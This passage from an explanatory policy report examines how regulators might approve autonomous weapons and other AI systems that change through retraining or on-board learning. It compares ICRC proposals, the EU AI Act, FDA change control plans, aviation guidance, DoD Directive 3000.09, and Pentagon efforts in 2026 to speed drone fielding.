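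Since 2021, the ICRC has called for a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that target people, ban those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and restrict all others. A weapon that learned during use would have trouble avoiding the second ban, because its users would have to predict what it would learn as well as what it would do. The treaty would not necessarily rule out retraining between missions if users understood the new version.

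Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In 2023 they asked a group of experts to draft elements of a possible agreement, and the group was due to report to the convention's review conference in November 2026. Many states want a binding treaty, but the United States, Russia and India have resisted one. The members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. Unless the members agree on how much a weapon can change before it counts as new, each country's lawyers will have to decide.

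### Civil rules for planned changes

Civil regulators have gone further in approving changes in advance. The European Union's AI Act requires a new assessment when a company substantially modifies a high-risk system. Changes to a system that keeps learning after sale do not count as substantial if the company determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. Developers must also reduce the risk that such a system trains on its own biased outputs, as can happen when software uses its own guesses as labels. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it could apply to a fire brigade's search robot but not to the same robot built only for an army.

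The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has a more detailed scheme. A 2022 law lets it approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with a device. Under the FDA's December 2024 guidance, the plan contains a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

For software that finds lung nodules in scans, the plan might let the company retrain it on images from new scanners if the new version finds at least 92% of the nodules in 2,000 scans that developers have never used. If the version passes, the company can release it without a new application. If it fails, or if the company wants to use the software on children when the plan covers only adults, the company cannot rely on the plan. The guidance also allows plans for changes the software makes automatically and for changes that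 differ between hospitals. On-board learning is therefore possible in principle, but the company has to specify the limits and tests beforehand.

Aviation regulators have been more cautious. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers models that developers train and freeze before approval. It excludes models that keep learning in operation. An aircraft maker can still retrain a model on the ground and seek approval for the new version, which is how most of the systems in the earlier cases change.

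Directive 3000.09 has no equivalent of the FDA's plan but would allow one. A changed weapon needs a new senior review only if it falls outside what officials approved, so officials could approve a list of planned changes and the tests each must pass. Developers could then retrain a drone within days to recognise new camouflage, while making only changes that officials had already permitted.

The medical scheme would be hard to apply to military systems, however. Doctors can often establish later whether a nodule was cancer, while an army may never learn what a drone hit or failed to notice. A medical company can usually collect thousands of scans before it releases an update, but an army may have only a few images of a new disguise. Armies also face enemies who may alter their equipment to fool the software, a problem medical companies do not have with scanner manufacturers.

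### Pressure to move faster

While the Pentagon was revising its directive, it also reorganised to buy and use autonomous weapons faster. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that Hegseth ordered the creation of a single manager for unmanned systems, who answers directly to senior leaders. On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced a command to bring the military's drone operations together, according to *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* quotes him as saying that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it".

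Hegseth assigned planning for the Autonomous Warfare Command to Project Agincourt, a one-year effort under Owen West, who took leave from running the Defense Innovation Unit. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a memo of 30 November set deadlines of 7 January 2027 for proposing a commander to Trump and 1 October 2027 for the command to begin limited operations. The command's mission includes helping the armed forces to "operationalize adaptation", which could mean faster retraining by people, drones that learn by themselves, or both.

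At the start of December, the command was still a plan. The National Law Review explains that the president can create it under existing law, but that some of the budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants may require legislation. The project's staff could already recommend investments and try out a new way of buying weapons that emphasises rapid testing and fielding. In October, the Army had ordered faster work on several autonomous systems, including artillery and combat vehicles, for use by the 2028 financial year.

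A Senate bill would create a similar command and give it authority over operational testing. The people who use the drones could then test an update within days and tell the developers what went wrong. But the same commander would be responsible for getting drones into service quickly and for finding problems that could delay them. An outside office could reduce this conflict by keeping the hidden test cases and comparing each update with the approved version.

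The Pentagon is also using AI more in choosing targets. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, describes an April 2026 revision of US targeting doctrine that foresees AI starting actions while people monitor them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. The official's statement goes further than Directive 3000.09, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not require a person to approve each attack.

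Hegseth's memo of 28 September on defences against drones shows how faster approval might work. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that officials must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. They must give a signed explanation for any refusal, and legal reviews of these weapons should take no more than 10 days once lawyers have the necessary information. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth issued a corrected version of the memo in November.

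Delay can be dangerous, since a defence that cannot recognise the latest drones may let them through. But the requirement to justify refusals gives officials another reason to approve. Even a 10-day legal review would more than double the wait for a model that developers could retrain in a week, so the pressure to approve would probably be greatest for weapons that change often.

*Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, reproduces an official release that tells the services not to repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use "unless a material change creates a new risk". This makes sense for a gun that two services buy in the same form. But when software learns, someone has to test the new version to find out whether the change has created a risk, so the rule cannot safely excuse a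 service from that testing.

The memo also allows interim and time-limited approvals when tests indicate that the risk is low or manageable. These could suit changing systems well. Officials might approve one version of a model for 30 days on a small number of machines, then extend the approval if the records from those machines and new hidden tests showed no decline. If nobody had checked the records by day 30, the approval would lapse and the machines would return to the previous version.
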